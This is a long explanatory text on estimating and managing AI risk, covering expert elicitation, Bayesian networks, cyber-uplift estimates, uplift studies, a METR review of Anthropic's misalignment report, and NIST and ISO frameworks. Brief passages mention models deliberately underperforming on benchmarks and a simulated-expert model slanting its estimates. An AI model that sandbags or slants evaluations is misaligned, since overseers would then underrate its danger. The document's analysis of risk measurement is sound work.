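In practice each expert gives a range for every parameter, so the sixth step is to combine the ranges by repeated simulation, as FAIR-P does for privacy. Each simulation uses one expert's figures throughout, so that it represents a view somebody holds. The resulting distribution supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance that AI adds more than $30 million a year".

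### How far one figure moves the answer

The table changes only the experts' estimate of the success rate with AI.

| Success rate with AI | Total annual damage | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $15 million | $5 million |
| 3% | $22.5 million | $12.5 million |
| 4% | $30 million | $20 million |
| 6% | $45 million | $35 million |

Few experts could justify an estimate of 3% over one of 4%, but moving from 3% to 4% raises the total by a third and AI's contribution by 60%. AI's contribution is the difference between two estimates, so an error in either one is a larger share of that difference than of the total.

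Errors in the estimates can also be correlated. Suppose the experts think it equally likely that a model is no help to attackers (1,000 attempts at 2%) or a great help (2,000 attempts at 4%). The averages are still 1,500 attempts and 3%, and multiplying them by the damage per successful attack still gives $22.5 million. But the damage will be either $10 million or $40 million, which averages $25 million. An analyst who treated the number of attempts and the success rate as independent would put the chance of the $40 million outcome at 25% instead of 50%.

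More people would presumably attempt an attack that is more likely to work, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this link. Such links are probably common. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop with 22 experts, note that a language model that is good at one stage of an attack tends to be good at the others. A risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be correlated, and most current risk models leave out all such correlations.

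### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can represent such links. It is a diagram in which arrows run from each event to the events whose probability it affects, and each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of its causes. In the example, the event "the model is a great help to attackers" would have arrows to both the number of attempts and the success rate, so the two would rise together.

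A network can also take in new evidence. Suppose 80% of models that greatly help attackers pass a certain test, but only 20% of harmless models do. If the model passes, the probability that it is a great help rises from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%

and the expected damage rises from $25 million to 0.8 × $40 million + 0.2 × $10 million = $34 million.

Murray and colleagues combine their estimates using a simple network of this kind that contains fault and event trees. Jackson, Raman and others have proposed relying more heavily on networks. Their version models each attack in less detail but includes defences. It estimates the probability that the danger has crossed a limit at which a government might require an audit or a pause in deployment.

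In a Bayesian network, an event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, far more than anyone could sensibly ask an expert to estimate. A standard network also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep reacting to each other.

### Broad bands instead of precise figures

Another response to poor data is to ask for less precision. Wisakanto and colleagues do this in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, the framework whose severity levels place deaths, dollars and displaced jobs side by side. Assessors sort likelihoods into bands that cover whole orders of magnitude, and cross them with the severity levels to reach one of ten levels of risk. For the likelihood they multiply three probabilities:

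P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying probabilities of 90%, 1% and 5% gives about 1 in 2,200. Doubling the probability of misuse gives about 1 in 1,100. Both estimates fall in a band from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, so two assessors who reached them would report the same level despite differing by a factor of two.

The bands also have the range compression of other risk matrices, so risks of different sizes can get the same rating. In the cyber example, $10 million without AI and $22.5 million with it would both fall in a band from $10 million to $100 million, which would hide AI's effect. Bands are useful for deciding whether a risk is worth worrying about at all, but they are a poor way to tell whether a new model has doubled it.

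The two methods also search for dangers differently. Assessors using the framework go through a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it can do in its surroundings and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to possible harms and backward from harms to the system. Murray and colleagues consider this systematic, but warn that it can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own selection is manageable because it leans towards past attacks, and they admit that it could miss new combinations, such as an AI agent attacking driverless cars. They think these are a small part of the risk over the next 12 months, but their method cannot test this assumption.

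### Asking experts, and checking the answers

All these methods depend on expert elicitation, a structured way of turning experts' knowledge into numbers. Murray and colleagues follow a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts first answer alone, so that nobody copies the most senior person. They then discuss their answers and can revise them privately, and the analysts combine the final answers. For each parameter, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two extremes. Asking for the extremes helps reduce overconfidence.

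An expert's estimates are easy to check once the true values are known. If an expert gives 20 ranges with 80% confidence, about 16 should contain the true value. If only 10 do, the ranges are too narrow. Murray and colleagues give their experts short exercises of this kind and have skilled forecasters question their reasoning. The exercises test how well experts judge their own uncertainty, but they can't check the estimates that go into the risk model, because nobody knows the true probability that a particular AI model will help an attacker through a particular stage.

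Murray and colleagues therefore tried an indirect check on the baseline estimates. They asked a cybersecurity expert to review 12 probabilities, having replaced three of them, and the reasons for them, with false ones. The expert objected to all three, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cyber attacks. The result is encouraging, but the test involved one reviewer and three planted errors, and an expert who can spot a wrong figure may still be unable to supply the right one.

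Human experts are also scarce. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the danger in question, so Murray and colleagues tried using a language model to play five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds. Its estimates rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, as expected, and agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts. Given two benchmarks of similar abilities, it produced estimates within 3.6 percentage points of each other. That is good consistency, but consistent estimates can all be too high or too low, and Murray and colleagues accept that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

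Participants in the workshop were divided about simulated experts. Jackson and colleagues point out that the method is circular, because the estimator is the same kind of system as the one being assessed, and that a more capable estimator might slant its answers. Benchmarks have a related problem. If a model deliberately does badly on them, or testers fail to draw out its full ability, every estimate that depends on its score will be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would outweigh the uncertainty in every other parameter.

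A stronger test is to publish predictions and later check them against what happened. Murray and colleagues plan to predict the results of experiments on AI-assisted hacking before anyone runs them. One of their risk models also predicts that once AI models master a benchmark called BountyBench, a type of ransomware attack will increase substantially, enough for security companies to notice. If models master the benchmark and the attacks don't increase, something in the risk model is wrong. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI models and attackers' habits keep changing.

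### What the estimates for cyber attacks look like

In a companion paper, Barrett, Murray and others applied the method to nine cyber scenarios. In Jackson and colleagues' summary, AI increased the risk across types of attack, in some scenarios by making attackers more capable, in others by letting them attack more often, and in others by bringing in people who could not have attacked before. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that human experts estimated AI's effect through the full procedure in only one of the nine scenarios.

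Anterola and colleagues apply the same approach to AI companies' own safety limits, which are hard to compare directly. Of the policies they examined, Google DeepMind's refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", OpenAI's describes what a model can do, and Anthropic's has no threshold for cyber attacks. Converting such limits into expected harm in dollars a year would put them on one scale.

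They first need a baseline, and they estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. This total includes spending on defence but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, a definition that is open to argument. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, so a limit based on them would greatly understate the harm.

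Anterola and colleagues then ask how far a developer would have to restrict access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, to keep the added harm below $1 billion a year. Their central answer is to about 1.5% of the exposure that public access would create. Dividing $1 billion by 1.5% shows that they expect public access to add about $67 billion a year. That figure rises and falls with the baseline:

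| Baseline cost of cybercrime | Added by public access | Exposure that keeps added harm below $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | About $13 billion | 7.5% of public level |
| $500 billion | About $67 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | About $133 billion | 0.75% |

Public access adds far more than $1 billion in every row, so that conclusion holds despite the uncertainty in the baseline. Whether a scheme that admits only vetted customers would be safe enough depends on which row is right and how well the vetting works. The other inputs are the researchers' own judgments, which they describe as illustrative. The comparison is also uneven, because they take the $1 billion from a Californian law that applies it to a single incident, whereas the $67 billion is a year's total across many attacks.

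Anterola and colleagues propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model can complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero. No model released before 2026 had done so. In ten attempts each, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded twice and Mythos Preview six times. The proposed limit doesn't depend on the dollar figures, and an outside tester could check whether a model has reached it.

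Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't trigger the limit, but one still could. With the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero after any success, and one success in ten puts it at about 0.25%. An unlucky series could also hide a real ability, since a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten times in a row. More attempts would make it easier to detect such an ability, but preventing a lucky run from triggering the limit requires a minimum rate above zero, which someone would have to justify.

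The indicators also become outdated quickly. Barrett, Murray and others relied mainly on the benchmarks BountyBench and Cybench. By July 2026 the best models scored about 93% on Cybench, so Anterola and colleagues rejected it as too easy.

### Measuring uplift by experiment

An experiment can replace some of the guesswork in the fifth step. In an uplift study, researchers give people the same task with different kinds of AI help, or none, and measure the difference in how well they do, which is called the uplift.

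In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR describes its pilot study of a harmless task, making a program for training an AI model run faster. Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to work. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

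METR compared two models, so it could measure how much more the newer one helps without a baseline free of AI, which is becoming hard to find. But the 1.8 figure does not measure how much Opus 4.6 already helped, so it cannot supply the "with AI" and "without AI" figures in the cyber example. Using the formula also requires converting the speed-up into a number of attacks or a chance of success, which again takes expert judgment.

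Uplift studies also go out of date. In a 2025 trial by the organisation Active Site, language models did not help novices with laboratory work as much as expected. One explanation was that the novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire only by doing. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the advice the models had given participants and found that it was often wrong. Newer models gave more accurate advice. The original result may therefore reflect the limits of mid-2025 models more than any lasting barrier, but only a new trial could show whether better advice leads to better laboratory work.

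No agreed method for such studies exists yet. On 24 November 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, published a first draft of one, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801), and it is accepting comments until 22 February. A common method would matter because an uplift figure depends on who takes part, how long they have, what they may use and which model is used for comparison. A regulator can't use two studies that differ on all four to determine which of two models is more dangerous.

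### Too little evidence on biological risk

Anterola and colleagues tried to set a numerical limit for biological weapons as they had for cyber attacks, but concluded that the evidence was insufficient. Working through the formula still helped them identify which evidence was missing. For their third subject, the automation of AI research, they gave up on estimating harm and based the limit on whether a new model breaks the existing trend in AI progress.

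As Murray and colleagues observe, the history of biological attacks provides an upper bound on the risk because so few have occurred, but the bound is loose. If a certain kind of attack has not happened in 30 years, we can say with 95% confidence only that it happens less than about once in ten years. If one such attack would cost $100 billion, the expected loss is anywhere from almost nothing to $10 billion a year. A limit of $1 billion a year falls inside that range, so we cannot tell from the record whether the risk was below that limit even before AI. Cyber analysts have data on thousands of attacks a year, and their baseline is still uncertain by a factor of ten.

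### An argument in place of a number

When numbers are unavailable, developers can defend a product with a safety case, which is a structured argument, based on evidence, that the product is safe enough for a particular use. A risk report that describes a danger as "low" without giving a number works in a similar way. Outsiders can examine its reasoning even though there is no calculation to repeat.

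In October 2026, METR reviewed such an argument in the section of Anthropic's risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

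In the review, Anthropic and METR agreed that the risk was "low" but for different reasons, which a single probability would have concealed. METR's reason will stop applying as models become more capable, whereas good safeguards might go on working. However, neither had to specify how low "low" was, so one could have meant 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000.

The review also depended on access to unpublished evidence. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Calculations can mislead in the same way if a company chooses which inputs to publish. Jackson and colleagues recommend giving the sensitive details to trusted technical bodies and the general findings to the public.

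### Is a rough number better than none?

Murray and colleagues argue that numerical predictions are useful because they can be shown to be wrong. If a risk model predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold and the damage stays flat, analysts know that they must revise the model, whereas almost any outcome is consistent with a prediction that damage will rise "significantly". Numbers also help locate disagreements between experts. Two people who both call a danger "moderate" may find, once they give numbers, that they agree on the number of attackers but that their estimates of the chance of success differ tenfold, so they know what to investigate next.

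Regulators can also compare a number with a limit, and enforce that limit in a way they could not enforce "very rarely". Under US aviation rules, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

Many of the workshop's participants, however, doubted that the available data justify detailed risk models. Such models can give a "false sense of accuracy" even when small changes in a weak assumption greatly alter the result. Some participants favoured combining several crude sources to get at least the order of magnitude. Adding detail to a model does not make its inputs better known, and a reader who sees "$12.5 million" may not ask whether it could as easily have been $5 million or $35 million.

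Publishing the range deals with part of this objection, but a range covers only the uncertainty that analysts put into the model. Suppose 999 successful attacks in every 1,000 cost $100,000 and one costs $400 million. The average is $0.5 million, as in the earlier example. But a file of 200 past attacks has an 82% chance of containing no $400 million attack, and an expert who studied such a file would put the average at $100,000. The estimate of total damage with AI would then fall from $22.5 million to $4.5 million, perhaps with a misleadingly narrow range around it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk in such cases, and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

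Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models with different assumptions, as climate scientists do. If all the models rank one safeguard above another, a government can act on that ranking even when their estimates of the total risk are far apart. Weather forecasters also give more weight to models that have predicted well, but analysts of AI catastrophes can't yet do that because their models have no record of predictions to compare.

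How accurate a risk estimate must be depends on its use. Ranking safeguards requires only that the errors affect all of them about equally. Certifying that a system is below a limit requires an upper estimate of the total risk, but most current methods produce something closer to a lower estimate because they add up only the scenarios that analysts chose to model. If the limit is $1 billion a year and the modelled scenarios total $0.8 billion, the omitted scenarios could still put the system over it. If the modelled scenarios total $1.2 billion and the estimates are sound, the system is over the limit even without counting the omitted ones.

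## What the NIST framework asks for and what it leaves open

A company needs a routine for taking its chosen measurements and acting on the results. The best-known American guidance on this is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF). The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directed NIST to write it, and NIST held three workshops and took comments on two drafts before publishing version 1.0 in January 2023. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) describes the framework as voluntary and suitable for organisations of any size, in any sector, using AI for any purpose. That breadth explains much of its vagueness, since no single test would suit both a hospital scanner and a program that recommends films.

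The framework divides the work into four functions. For the company that screens CVs, they might look like this:

- **Govern.** The company sets its policies and decides who is responsible, for example which manager can switch the program off.
- **Map.** Staff describe what the program is for and whom it could harm, such as qualified applicants from group B.
- **Measure.** They assess the risks on that list and keep track of them, perhaps by comparing selection rates.
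- **Manage.** They decide which risks to deal with first and act, for instance by changing the cutoff score or going back to human recruiters.

Govern applies to everything the organisation does with AI, while the other three apply to a particular system. Each function breaks down into categories and then into numbered items, and an online companion called the Playbook lists suggested actions for each item.

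NIST had considered including "implementation tiers" in the AI RMF, which its Cybersecurity Framework uses to grade how thoroughly an organisation manages its risks. It left them out of the first draft, saying it might add them later if people thought they would help, and version 1.0 has none. Tiers would have graded a company's procedures rather than the harm it does, but they would have given outsiders a rough way to compare two companies that both say they follow the framework.

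### The 22 items under Measure

The Playbook's chapter on *Measure*, the third function in NIST's framework, covers 22 items. In the table, "quantity" means NIST names something specific to calculate or count. "Process" means it mainly asks the company to document, consult or review. "Open" means it asks for a measurement but leaves the company to find the metric.

| Item | Subject | One suggested action | Type |
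|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Choosing metrics, starting with the most serious risks | Record which risks the company will not measure, and why | Open |
| 1.2 | Checking that the metrics still suit the system | Assess whether results from one setting hold in another | Process |
| 1.3 | Involving people who did not build the system | Use a separate testing team | Process |
| 2.1 | Documenting tests | Use standard fact sheets for data and models | Process |
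| 2.2 | Studies that involve people | Compare the intended users with the actual ones | Process |
| 2.3 | Performance in realistic conditions | Measure false positive and false negative rates | Quantity |
| 2.4 | Monitoring in use | Compare results with those from before release | Open |
| 2.5 | Validity and reliability | Find ways to measure construct validity | Open |
| 2.6 | Safety | Count injuries and time the response to failures | Quantity |
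| 2.7 | Security | Time how long testers take to get past the safeguards | Quantity |
| 2.8 | Transparency and accountability | Count complaints and staff overrides | Quantity |
| 2.9 | Explaining the system's output | Test whether explanations are accurate and clear | Open |
| 2.10 | Privacy | Calculate how well a data set hides individuals | Quantity |
| 2.11 | Fairness | Compare selection and error rates between groups | Quantity |
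| 2.12 | Environment | Estimate greenhouse gas emissions | Quantity |
| 2.13 | Reviewing the measurements themselves | Consider description in place of overly complex methods | Process |
| 3.1 | Tracking known and new risks | Compare the system with human performance | Process |
| 3.2 | Risks that are hard to measure | Record how often they occur and how severe they are | Open |
| 3.3 | Complaints and appeals | Analyse the rate and results of appeals | Process |
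| 4.1 | Consulting users and experts about measurement | Compare internal measurements with users' feedback | Process |
| 4.2 | Checking results with experts | Record how often people override the system | Process |
| 4.3 | Tracking improvement or decline | Develop baseline measures of trustworthiness | Open |

By this count, seven items name a quantity, nine describe a process and six leave the metric open. Another reader might sort a few differently. Items 3.3 and 4.2, for example, mention rates but are mainly about collecting and using feedback.

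### The quantities NIST names

Item 2.11, on fairness, has the most detailed procedure. The company first identifies the types of harm that could occur, such as lost opportunities or stereotyping, and the groups that might suffer them, including combinations of groups. It then quantifies the harm using a general fairness metric, if appropriate, and metrics it develops with the affected communities. Finally, it looks for differences in harm that matter in the setting and checks how far they depend on the data.

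NIST names several metrics for the third step. The CV program advances 20% of group A and 14% of group B, and it rejects 30% of the qualified applicants in each group. Its results on four of NIST's metrics are:

| Metric | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference | Selection rates | 6 percentage points |
| Equal opportunity difference | Shares of qualified applicants who advance | 0 |
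| Average absolute odds difference | The average of the gap in the previous row and the gap in false positive rates | 1.6 percentage points |
| Standardised mean difference | Average scores, assuming bell curves of equal spread | 0.24 standard deviations |

A company could truthfully report no gap, a small gap or a six-point gap for the same program, depending on the metric it chose. The reference list for item 2.11 includes Chouldechova's paper on why such metrics conflict, but the suggested actions do not include a rule for choosing between them.

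For privacy, NIST lists three related measures. A data set is *k*-anonymous if everyone in it shares their identifying details, such as age band and postcode, with at least *k* − 1 other people. Suppose the company shares a data set on past applicants that is *k*-anonymous with *k* = 5. If all five people in one age band and postcode mentioned the same illness in their CVs, anyone who knows that a neighbour is among the five learns of the neighbour's illness. *l*-diversity addresses this by counting how many different values of the sensitive detail appear in each group. *t*-closeness compares the mix of values in each group with the mix in the whole data set.

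These measures have exact definitions, and two assessors who agreed on which details are identifying would get the same answer from the same data. But they measure what Rismani and colleagues would call an attribute of the data. They can't show how many people a snooper has identified or what happened to those people afterwards.

The security measures depend heavily on who does the testing. If an expert team gets past a safeguard in two hours and a weaker team needs 40, a company that hires the weaker team will report a safer system. Counts of staff overrides are also ambiguous. If recruiters reverse only 1% of the program's rejections, they may agree with the other 99% or may not have checked them. The company could find out by giving recruiters some CVs without the program's verdict and seeing how often their decisions match it.

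The safety item includes injuries, which are easy to count, but a CV program doesn't cause any. The environmental item comes closest to the measures toxicologists use, because energy, water and greenhouse gases all have agreed physical units. NIST still leaves the company to decide how much is acceptable.

### Where the metric is left open

In item 2.5, on construct validity, NIST warns about indicators for things nobody can observe directly. One of its examples, "hireability", fits the CV program exactly. To show validity, the company would have to check whether past managers' reviews reflect how well people did the job. This is good advice, and many of the benchmarks that Desai and colleagues tested would have benefited from it. But NIST does not say how much evidence is enough, or what a company should do if the indicator fails.

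Item 2.4, on monitoring, leaves a similar gap. Suppose the program's impact ratio was 0.70 in the first year, and in the next three months it advances 500 of 2,500 applicants from group A and 124 of 1,000 from group B, so the ratio falls to 0.62. NIST suggests using statistical tests and confidence intervals to judge such changes. The 95% interval for the new ratio runs from 0.52 to 0.74, so the fall could easily be chance. A company could follow the Playbook and either wait for more data or suspend the program.

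Item 3.2 is the strangest of the six because it covers risks that existing techniques can't measure well, yet one of its suggested actions is to determine how often they occur and how severe they are. A company couldn't do this reliably, so it would have to use rough judgments, which have all the problems of risk matrices.

Item 1.1 may be the most useful of the open items. Under it, companies should record which risks they will not measure and why, and list the metrics they considered but didn't use. An outsider who saw these records could tell whether a company had left out an embarrassing figure. But the framework is voluntary and doesn't oblige companies to publish them, and under item 1.2 each company decides how often to share its metrics and with whom.

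### Tolerance is up to the company

The Playbook calls for limits in at least five places. Companies are to define acceptable limits for a system's performance, thresholds for how representative their data are, acceptable differences between groups and acceptable use of resources. Under the safety item, they must also show that the risk remaining after precautions does not exceed their risk tolerance. The company chooses the limit in every case, because the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance".

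A company whose system fails the safety item can therefore pass it either by reducing the risk or by tolerating more of it. NIST defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. This definition suits an investment, where the company risks its own money, but most of the risk from the CV program falls on applicants, who have no say in how much the company accepts.

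### Two honest reports

Suppose Firm X and Firm Y each use a different CV program. Each receives 10,000 applications a year from group A and 4,000 from group B, and 480 of the group B applicants are qualified. Both firms follow the Playbook, choose a metric that suits their policies and set a limit before they test.

| | Firm X | Firm Y |
|---|---|---|
| Metric in its report | Impact ratio | Difference in selection rates |
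| Its own limit | At least 0.80 | At most 10 percentage points |
| Result | 0.70 | 8 percentage points |
| Conclusion | Outside tolerance | Within tolerance |
| Selection rates, A and B | 20% and 14% | 20% and 12% |
| Shortfall in group B, at group A's rate | 240 people | 320 people |
| Qualified applicants in group B whom it rejects | 30% | 40% |

The last three rows show that Firm Y treats applicants less fairly than Firm X on every count. Someone who read only the two reports would see just the first four rows and conclude that Firm Y is fairer. If the firms had swapped metrics and limits, Firm X would have passed with a gap of 6 points and Firm Y would have failed with a ratio of 0.60.

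Neither firm lied or broke a rule, but they could fix much of the problem by publishing how many people applied and how many were selected in each group. Readers could then calculate either metric for both firms. Error rates would be harder because each firm would first have to find out who was qualified, and the two might define "qualified" differently.

Counts would not settle the other differences. The firms may hire for different jobs, so a gap might be justified at one but not the other. They may also use different baselines. NIST suggests comparing a system with simpler models, human performance or other manual benchmarks, but the same program can do better than a firm's old recruiters and worse than a simple checklist. And if Firm X also leaked health details from 50 CVs while Firm Y leaked none, the framework provides no way to weigh those leaks against the 80 extra people in Firm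 Y's shortfall.

### Attempts to go further

NIST adapts the framework to particular technologies through documents called profiles. Cybersecurity Dive notes that NIST published a profile for generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content) in 2024, a year after the framework. The profile lists twelve risks, including invented facts and help with making weapons, and suggests about 200 actions. It gave developers a much more specific list of hazards but did not set limits or put the twelve risks on one scale.

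The ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), which NIST also launched in 2024, was a more direct attempt at measurement. It examines the same application in three ways. In model testing, evaluators give it set tasks and check the replies. In red teaming, people try to make it misbehave. In field testing, people use it much as they ordinarily would. The pilot tested applications based on language models on everyday tasks, such as planning meals and discussing television series without revealing the plot.

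Using all three tests on one application could show whether the tests that are easier to run predict what happens to users, a link missing from the measures that Rismani and colleagues reviewed. In a field test, evaluators observe people as well as output, but they may not find harm to users, because a volunteer who spends an hour planning meals doesn't rely on the advice the way someone on a medical diet would.

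ARIA combines its results into the Contextual Robustness Index. Any such index depends on how its designers combine the parts. Suppose an application's risk scores 2 out of 10 in model tests, 3 in field tests and 7 in red teaming. The average, 4, may be a better guide to ordinary use than the highest score, but a regulator worried about deliberate misuse would care more about the 7. Readers therefore need the separate scores and the rule for combining them, as well as the combined score.

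In July 2026 NIST announced AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will provide exclusive data for grading models' performance in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Common test data would remove one of the differences between Firm X and Firm Y, because every model would answer the same questions. If NIST also keeps the data away from developers, they can't train their models on the answers. But performance grades don't directly measure harm. A model that answers 95% of medical questions correctly may do more harm than one that answers 80%, if people trust it enough to stop seeing a doctor.

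### Risk in financial terms

Much of NIST's other recent work, such as its updated Privacy Framework, its report on incident management and its draft guidance on uplift studies, covers one subject at a time. The October 2026 draft revision of Special Publication 800-221, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), is broader and covers how organisations fit technology risks into their wider risk management. It proposes that departments record their technology risks in registers, which then feed into a risk profile for the whole enterprise.

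NIST's announcement *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists "super intelligence" among the technologies, alongside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. Organisations would combine information from all of these and express the risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with ordinary business risks and decide where to spend money. This is the closest NIST has come to a common scale, but it measures effects on the enterprise.

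The CV program's shortfall of 240 interviews meant about 48 lost job offers. If each lost offer costs the applicant $12,000 in wages before they find other work, the applicants lose $576,000 a year. But if the company expects a 5% chance of a lawsuit that would cost it $2 million, it enters that risk in its register at $100,000. Suppose it also has an old server with a 10% chance of a failure that would cost it $3 million. It enters this risk at $300,000, so it replaces the server first, although the failure would harm nobody outside the company.

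Harm that people never discover hardly counts, as in NIST's worksheets for privacy risk. If the chance of a lawsuit falls to 0.5% because applicants don't know they were harmed, the entry drops to $10,000, even though the applicants lose as much as before.

Describing harm in terms of an organization's mission could work better in the public sector. An agency that exists to pay benefits fails at its mission each time it wrongly refuses someone, so its register could count wrongful refusals directly. A private employer's mission rarely includes the interests of people it doesn't hire. The employer could add a separate column to its register for losses to outsiders, so that executives see both the $100,000 and the $576,000 before deciding what to fix.

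### The revision

The framework is now changing, partly for political reasons. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

The effect on measurement depends on how broadly NIST interprets the list of topics to remove. Greenhouse gas emissions are part of item 2.12, one of the few items with agreed units. The fairness item mentions equity, and other parts of the Playbook recommend a demographically diverse team, but bias and discrimination are not on the list. NIST could delete a few words and keep the fairness metrics, or it could cut much more. Neither would change employers' duties under discrimination law or the CV program's ratio of 0.70, but companies that use the Playbook as a checklist might stop calculating the metrics NIST removes.

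On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI (super intelligence) Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. NIST's diagram of the framework still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The agency plans to update the Playbook only after revising the framework, so for now companies have the existing suggestions.

NIST could keep the four functions and make results more comparable by adding a short list of figures that every company using the framework should report, such as the number of people affected, the results for each group, the number of cases left out and the baseline. Firm X and Firm Y could still choose their own metrics, but readers could check how much that choice affected the results.

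### Is flexibility a weakness?

A framework that lets a company choose both the metric and the limit leaves a lot of room for what Gasiola and colleagues call risk hacking. The company can try several metrics, report the one that looks best and set its tolerance just beyond that result. It can then say it follows NIST's guidance, which may reassure customers who assume this means the system passed a test. A voluntary framework also has the least influence on the companies that most need it, because they can ignore it.

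The main argument for the framework is that the metrics aren't ready, and a process can stay in place when any particular metric is replaced. If NIST had picked one bias benchmark in 2023 and required a minimum score, companies might still be training their models to pass it, even though Desai and colleagues later found that bias benchmarks often disagree. NIST repeats its warning that people can game metrics in item 2.13.

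New York City's hiring law offers some evidence both for and against prescribing a metric. Because the city prescribed one, Gerchick and colleagues could collect 116 audits and compare them. Nobody could compare 116 sets of records kept under the NIST framework, even if the companies published them. But the city also prescribed a poor rule for tools that give scores, the median-based rate that made the CV program look fairer than it was.

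The immaturity of current metrics is therefore a much stronger reason to avoid fixed formulas and limits than to avoid requiring reports of the underlying counts. A count of applicants and interviews doesn't become obsolete when researchers invent a better fairness metric. Reporting counts would not work for stereotyping, because researchers disagree about what to count, so NIST's reliance on process is easier to defend there.

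Better metrics will not settle how much discrimination or danger to accept, so the immaturity of current metrics does not explain why the company should set that limit. NIST has a practical reason for leaving the choice open, because it publishes guidance and does not regulate employers or software companies. Courts, legislators and industry regulators would have to set the limits instead, and in hiring they have mostly not done so.

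### Does using the framework reduce harm?

Nobody seems to have published a study showing that organisations do less harm after they adopt the framework, or less than similar organisations that don't. The framework may well help, because a company that has to list the people its program could harm will probably notice problems it would otherwise have missed. But companies that volunteer to adopt it are likely to be more careful in the first place, so a simple comparison between adopters and others would exaggerate the benefit.

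Comparing reports of harm could mislead in the opposite direction, because the Playbook encourages companies to set up channels for complaints and appeals. If adopting the framework cut the number of people harmed from 100 a year to 60 but raised the share who reported the harm from 10% to 30%, recorded cases would rise from 10 to 18.

A better study would use an outcome that does not depend on complaints. For example, researchers could recruit employers that use hiring software, offer a random half of them free help with adopting the framework, and calculate selection rates for every employer a year later from the same kind of records. They would compare all the employers offered help with all the others, whether or not they adopted the framework, because more careful companies might be more likely to adopt it. The study would cover only one kind of harm, and some employers might not want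 to share their records. It would also need many employers, because impact ratios at small companies vary a lot by chance.

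## What ISO and European standards specify

NIST does not certify the companies that use its framework. A company that wants a certificate needs a formal standard, in which a committee of experts sets requirements that an outsider can check. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish AI standards jointly, and the engineers' association IEEE publishes its own. Two European bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing others to support the EU's AI Act.

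### Certifying a company or testing a product

Some standards set a limit for a product. IEC 60601-1, the safety standard for electrical medical equipment, caps the current that may leak from a machine into a patient and describes how to measure it. Two laboratories that test the same machine should agree on whether it passes. Other standards describe how an organisation should work. An auditor checks that it has policies, trained staff, records and regular reviews, and can issue a certificate without testing its products.

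Suppose a committee adopted the four-fifths rule for the CV program and required an impact ratio of at least 0.80. It would still have to decide how to treat differences that could be due to chance. The table applies three possible rules to the large company and to the one a tenth of its size, with group A's selection rate at 20% in every case.

| Rule | Large company, ratio 0.85 | Large company, ratio 0.70 | Small company, ratio 0.70 |
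|---|---|---|---|
| The measured ratio must be at least 0.80 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| The whole 95% interval must lie above 0.80 | Fail (0.79 to 0.92) | Fail | Fail |
| Some of the 95% interval must lie above 0.80 | Pass | Fail (0.64 to 0.76) | Pass (0.53 to 0.92) |

The second rule fails a program that probably meets the limit, and the third lets a small company pass with a ratio that would fail a large one. The main AI standards don't specify which rule to use, because none of them sets a limit.

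| Document | Subject | Names metrics? | Sets a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages its AI work | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Guidance on managing AI risks | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Guidance on assessing a system's effects on people and society | No | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 | Sources of bias and ways to measure it | Yes, several | No |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Techniques for reducing bias in programs that classify or predict | None prescribed | No |
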